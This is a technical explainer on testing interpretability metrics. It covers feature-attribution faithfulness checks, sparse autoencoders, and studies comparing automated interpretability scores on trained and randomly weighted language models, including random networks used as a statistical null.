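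Not all of the other failures show that an explanation is wrong. Shifting each feature of the original linear model by 1 changes the output by 3, 2 and 1, which are the weights. The terms (3, 6, 1) account exactly for the output, but their rank correlation with those effects is only 0.5. They also fail on proportionality, since the top two attributions have a ratio of 2 and the corresponding effects a ratio of 0.67. The test favours explanations that measure slopes. LIME fits a local slope, while SHAP divides up the prediction, which may partly explain why LIME does better on both scores.

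Spieker and colleagues test SHAP and LIME, but their models would also suit a test of the metrics. One could explain two equally accurate models and score each explanation on both models, as in the two-by-two design from the previous section. Since both models work, a metric couldn't pass just because one of them has flat or erratic outputs. But sixteen sets of boosted trees trained on the same data may be too alike for that design.

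### Changes that should cause no reaction

A change can also be useful because it should have no effect. Add 10 to every feature in the linear example and subtract 60 from the output to compensate:

$$f'(x') = 3x'_1 + 2x'_2 + x'_3 - 60, \qquad x' = x + 10$$

The input (1, 3, 1) becomes (11, 13, 11), and the output is still 10. Every other input also keeps its original output, so the two models compute the same function of the original data. For an image network, this would be like brightening every picture and adjusting the first layer to cancel the difference.

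This test is stricter than the test for noise resilience. Minor noise slightly alters the input or the model, so a small change in the score may be correct. In this test, nothing relevant has changed, so any difference in the score of the same explanation is an error.

Faithfulness Correlation fails this test if it keeps using zero as the fill value. The shift lowers the score of the terms (3, 6, 1) from 1.00 to 0.58 and raises that of the weights (3, 2, 1) from 0.40 to 0.98, which reverses their ranking. This happens because 0 now corresponds to −10 in the original data. Moving the fill value to 10 restores both scores. The metric passes without adjustment if it fills with the dataset's average, because the average moves with the data.

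Max-Sensitivity also fails, because it divides by the length of the input, which the shift increases about sixfold. A method like Gradient returns the same explanations as before, but its score drops to about a sixth of its earlier value. The shift doesn't affect Local Lipschitz Estimate.

Explanation methods can fail too. The gradient method returns (3, 2, 1) both times, but multiplying the weights by the feature values now gives (33, 26, 11), which puts feature 1 first instead of feature 2. To test the metric alone, we therefore have to keep the explanation fixed. Checking that the predictions are the same is also not enough, because people can alter a model to change its explanations without changing its predictions.

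### Choosing between the designs

Each design gives up some of the simplicity of random weights in return for a clearer expectation.

| Design | What it can show that random weights can't | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the reason for an answer | Whether the metric prefers the explanation that names the right reason | The edit worked, and the model uses the edited fact |
| Graded changes | Whether the reaction grows with the change in the function | The chosen distances capture what matters in both the function and the explanation |
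| Equally accurate models | Whether the metric can tell two working models apart | The models really depend on different features |
| A shift that the model cancels | Whether the metric reacts when nothing relevant has changed | The fill values move with the data |

The cancelled-shift test needs the weakest assumption, since anyone can verify that the two models are equivalent. However, a metric that gives every explanation the same score would pass it. On edited models, that metric would get a diagnosticity of exactly 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

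## Interpretability scores on trained and random language models

Researchers have also used random models to test the scores for a newer kind of explanation, which describes a language model's internal activity. They extract thousands of recurring patterns from this activity, and a second language model describes each one in words. The score measures how well the description predicts where the pattern occurs. In the main experiment so far, explanations of large models scored about the same whether the models' weights were random or trained.

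### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates that list. These numbers are the model's activations. Looking at them one at a time is often uninformative. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

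One proposed reason is superposition. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts matter for any one token.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the list of activations x, and it approximates x as a weighted sum:

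$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here b is a constant, $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i$ is a number of at least zero that gives the strength of that direction for the current token. Each hidden unit i is a "latent". The encoder computes the strengths from x, and the decoder stores the directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

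Suppose b is zero and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) can be written exactly as 1.2 of the first direction plus 1.6 of the second, or as 2 of the third. Total activity is 2.8 with the first two directions and 2 with the third, so the penalty is lower when the third is used alone. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

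This objective does not measure how the model uses its activations, so an autoencoder can also learn to reconstruct the activations of a random network.

### How a description gets its score

Autoencoders often have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers automate the descriptions. Software collects passages in which a latent is strongly active, and a language model writes a description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to make predictions about other passages, and there are three common ways to score these predictions:

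- In simulation, it predicts how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the latent is active.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and it decides whether the highlighting fits the description.

For example, if the description is "the word *vegetables*", highlighting "vegetables" fits and highlighting "fruits" doesn't. Researchers usually report fuzzing scores as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a correctly highlighted passage is rated higher than an incorrectly highlighted one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

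EleutherAI, a research group that develops scoring software, warns that such methods are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. For example, a latent might respond to "vegetables" only in recipes. The description "the word *vegetables*" would be too broad, but the score would barely drop because few random passages contain the word outside a recipe.

These scores also differ from faithfulness metrics like pixel-flipping because they measure how well a description matches a latent's activity, not whether the model's output depends on that latent.

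### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and five versions of each:

- The trained model.
- The "step-0" model, with the actual weights from before training began.
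- A re-randomised model, in which every weight matrix is redrawn from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance.
- A re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, both for reading tokens in and for predicting the next one.
- A control, which is the trained model with noise in place of the token embeddings. Each token gets a fresh random vector every time it occurs.

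Heap and colleagues trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each layer they studied, which in the largest model meant every fourth layer. They used 100 million tokens of web text to train each one. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer has activations, and kept the 32 most active. They then sampled 100 latents per autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write and test descriptions of them.

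For the largest model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and random versions overlap, while the control is close to chance. Heap and colleagues also list the scores of 16 latents for each version, two from each layer. The table shows the averages over those 16 and the share of pairs in which a trained latent scored higher than one from the other version. A share of 50% means that the score doesn't distinguish the two versions.

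| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average fuzzing score | Pairs in which the trained latent scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | – |
| Step-0 | 0.84 | 55% |
| Re-randomised | 0.87 | 47% |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 48% |
| Control | 0.49 | 100% |

Sixteen latents are a small sample, but their scores are consistent with the full curves. They also suggest that the score depends on layer depth. In the trained model, the average score falls from 0.92 in the first half of the layers to 0.79 in the second half. In the three random versions, it rises slightly, to between 0.87 and 0.90. With only eight latents per half, the difference could be due to chance.

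The other common measures of autoencoder quality gave similar results. The control's activations were often much harder to reconstruct, while the random models were generally closer to the trained one. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did, possibly because they keep the size of the trained weights. One measure, the increase in the model's prediction error when reconstructions replace the real activations, is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly with either the real activations or the reconstructions.

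The results held up when Heap and colleagues varied the autoencoder's width and sparsity on the 160-million-parameter model, and when they used ten times as much training text on two of the models. On the one-billion-parameter model, they also tried a very small autoencoder with only twice as many latents as activations and four latents active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the latents capture most of what is in the activations.

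### What the score reacts to

The score reacts, roughly, to noise in the input but not to randomness in the model. Random embeddings alone don't lower it, since the step-0 and fully re-randomised models also have them and score as well as the trained model. In those models a token gets the same random vector every time, whereas in the control it gets a new one. The control's activity is therefore almost unrelated to the text, and no description of the text could predict it. A working metric should at least give the control a score near 0.5.

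In a random model, by contrast, a latent can respond very reliably to a particular token. One latent in the re-randomised model responds to the word "vegetables", and its description, which names the word, scores 0.96. The description is correct. As with attributions, an explanation of a random model can be faithful to it, but the high score is not evidence that the model learned something about vegetables.

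Some descriptions are more doubtful. Another latent in the same model is described as "polite expressions of gratitude", with a score of 0.95, but all five passages shown contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The latent may also respond to words of thanks in passages that aren't shown. If it doesn't, the description is wrong despite its high score.

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the models. For each latent, they took its most strongly activating passages and worked out what share of its total activity fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and it grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. The 16 printed latents per version show the difference:

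| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average entropy | Pairs in which the trained latent had higher entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.33 | – |
| Step-0 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Re-randomised | 0.09 | 79% |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.12 | 77% |
| Control | 0.54 | 16% |

Entropy increases with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stays low in the random models.

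The control has the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score. In the printed sample, four of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, and none of the 64 others do. One of the four responds to words related to death and mourning, and scores 0.87. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary and don't treat it as a direct measure of abstractness. A latent that responds to twenty spellings of one name would also have high entropy.

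### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may amplify sparse structure or even create it.

The case for preservation starts with a single layer. Suppose the activations are x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, the columns of D are the concepts' directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

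$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same few concepts are active as before, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder trained on Wx can look for the new directions instead. Text is sparse in a basic sense, because each position contains one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A random network can pass this sparsity on without having learned anything.

To test for amplification, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five directions active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs. They repeated this with normally distributed noise as a control. For the inputs, the structured data allowed much sparser reconstructions than the noise. The gap was much smaller for the outputs, because they were fairly sparse whatever the input. Real word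 vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for language models. Amplification could help explain why the activations of random models are easy to reconstruct, but it can't by itself explain the high interpretability scores. A description can predict a latent's activity only if the activations retain some information about the tokens, and sparse activity that a network creates out of noise would be unrelated to the text.

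The results also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on chess games, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In language, many concepts have their own rare words, so a latent that tracks a word looks meaningful. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the position of several pieces and has no token of its own.

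### An earlier check on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had compared a trained and a randomised transformer two years earlier. Their model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and their main autoencoder had 4,096 latents. The language model Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent from 49 examples and then predicted its activity on up to 60 others.

The appendix of *Towards Monosemanticity* reports a higher median on the main automated score for the randomised model, although Heap and colleagues cite the paper as a case in which automated scores distinguished random from trained models. Bricken and colleagues traced the higher median to latents that respond to a single token. The randomised model had more of these latents, and they were more strictly limited to one token, which made their activations trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model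 scored higher.

The trained model also did better on two other checks. In the first, a person rated a random set of latents for how well an interpretation fitted both the passages and the latent's effect on the output. In the second, Claude read a latent's description and judged which of 100 tokens could plausibly come next. Half of the tokens were random, and half were among those that the latent makes more likely. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents, 0.53 for its individual neurons and 0.50 (chance) for the randomised model.

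This last check involves the path from the latent to the model's output, which simulation and fuzzing don't use. Bricken and colleagues find its reaction to randomisation unsurprising, because random output weights can't have a sensible relation to the description. The randomisation test is therefore easy for this check to pass, but fuzzing has no comparable link to what the model does.

Heap and colleagues also report that random models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and that the gap with trained models narrowed as the models grew. The one-layer result doesn't quite fit this trend, because the randomised model had the higher median even at that small size. However, the two studies differed in how they scored, which parts of the model they examined and how they randomised the model, so the evidence for the trend comes only from the Pythia models.

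### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. If the usual metrics show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful directions, one that couldn't learn them should do much worse. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

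- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini described 200 latents and then judged which of 100 passages activated each one, so chance is 0.50. For probing, the researchers used a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most informative latent. For editing, they swapped latents to change one fact about a subject without changing others. A successful edit might make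 the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

The restricted autoencoders score close to the trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures use the best restricted version for each metric. The full results for BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder, are more mixed. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than using the average activations.

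| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scores best on interpretability and editing, but it is the least random of the three. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction of length 1 gain a learned component of length 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 can be a very strong signal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to a given true feature, but a latent can be useful at a much lower similarity. When they tightened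 the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, compared with 0.55 when the directions cannot move.

The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen and frozen-decoder versions both have a learned encoder, so the frozen-encoder version is the stricter test for this score. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the fully trained version. The score is therefore lower when the encoder is random, but it gives little information about whether the decoder's directions are right.

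The editing scores should also be compared with a reference level, which is about 0.5. The score averages two parts, changing the target fact and preserving the others, and doing nothing should fail completely at the first and succeed at the second. The experiments with Llama 3 happen to confirm this. One frozen autoencoder had evidently failed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma. The small gaps between frozen and trained autoencoders in those settings mean little, because hardly any of the edits worked. On layer 12, where editing did work, the frozen decoder lost about three quarters of the trained version's advantage over 0.5.

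The probing results are the best evidence that a standard metric is too lenient. The frozen decoder kept 0.19 of the trained version's 0.22 advantage over chance. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. Even so, the trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. Most of these results therefore do not show that the frozen versions "match" the trained ones, though the gaps are much smaller than one would hope.

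### Autoencoders with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data, where the correct directions are known. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. They counted a direction as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

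When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

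TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions could be found, so the other types didn't fail because the task was impossible. But it doesn't show that TopK solves the problem for real models. On Gemma, restricted versions of TopK came as close to the fully trained version as restricted versions of the other types did to theirs. The experiment is most informative about explained variance, which was almost the same for autoencoders that recovered 7% and 43% of the directions.

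### Random networks as a statistical null

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. Its example uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of the sentences at p < 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicts sentiment better than chance.

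Correcting for multiple tests should remove those correlations. It doesn't help when an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network, as with the fuzzing scores on Pythia. For such cases, the paper recommends using random networks as the null hypothesis. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random ones. In the usual form of this test, the p-value is

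$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}$$

where s is the trained network's score, $s_b$ is the score of random network b, and # counts the random networks that score at least as high. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is just under 0.05 for 20 random networks.

The three random versions of Pythia-6.9B can serve as an illustrative null distribution. Two of them have a higher average fuzzing score than the trained model in the printed sample, so p = (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. On entropy, the trained model scores above all three, so p = 1/4. This is the smallest p-value possible with three random networks, and reaching 0.05 would require at least 16 more.

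This approach tests only whether a score is high enough to be evidence of something that training added. Unlike the reaction test, it doesn't require assuming that explanations of a random network are wrong, or that a good metric must give them low scores. The paper describes a common error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, for instance when they show that a concept can be read from the activations and treat this as proof that the network computes it. Citing a high fuzzing score as proof of a learned concept is the same kind of error.

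Besides random weights, the paper lists other possible nulls: re-initialising a single block of the network, randomly rotating its activations, shuffling the labels and using partly trained versions. The right choice depends on the claim. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in one of the Pythia variants, shows whether a concept was already present in them. A random rotation would be a poor null for sparse autoencoders, because an autoencoder trained on the rotated activations could learn directions rotated to match and produce the same latents and score.

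*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests need not take much computation, since many methods require no retraining and some nulls take a single pass through the network. Autoencoders are an exception, because a new one must be trained for each random network. Heap and colleagues report about 70 hours on one high-end processor for each version of the largest Pythia model, so 20 random networks would take around 1,400 hours. The smallest model takes an hour per version, so 20 would take less than a day.

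The paper acknowledges that beating random networks is also a weak test. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and all of them may score higher than anything found in a random one. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, together with the uncertainty, instead of choosing one. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.
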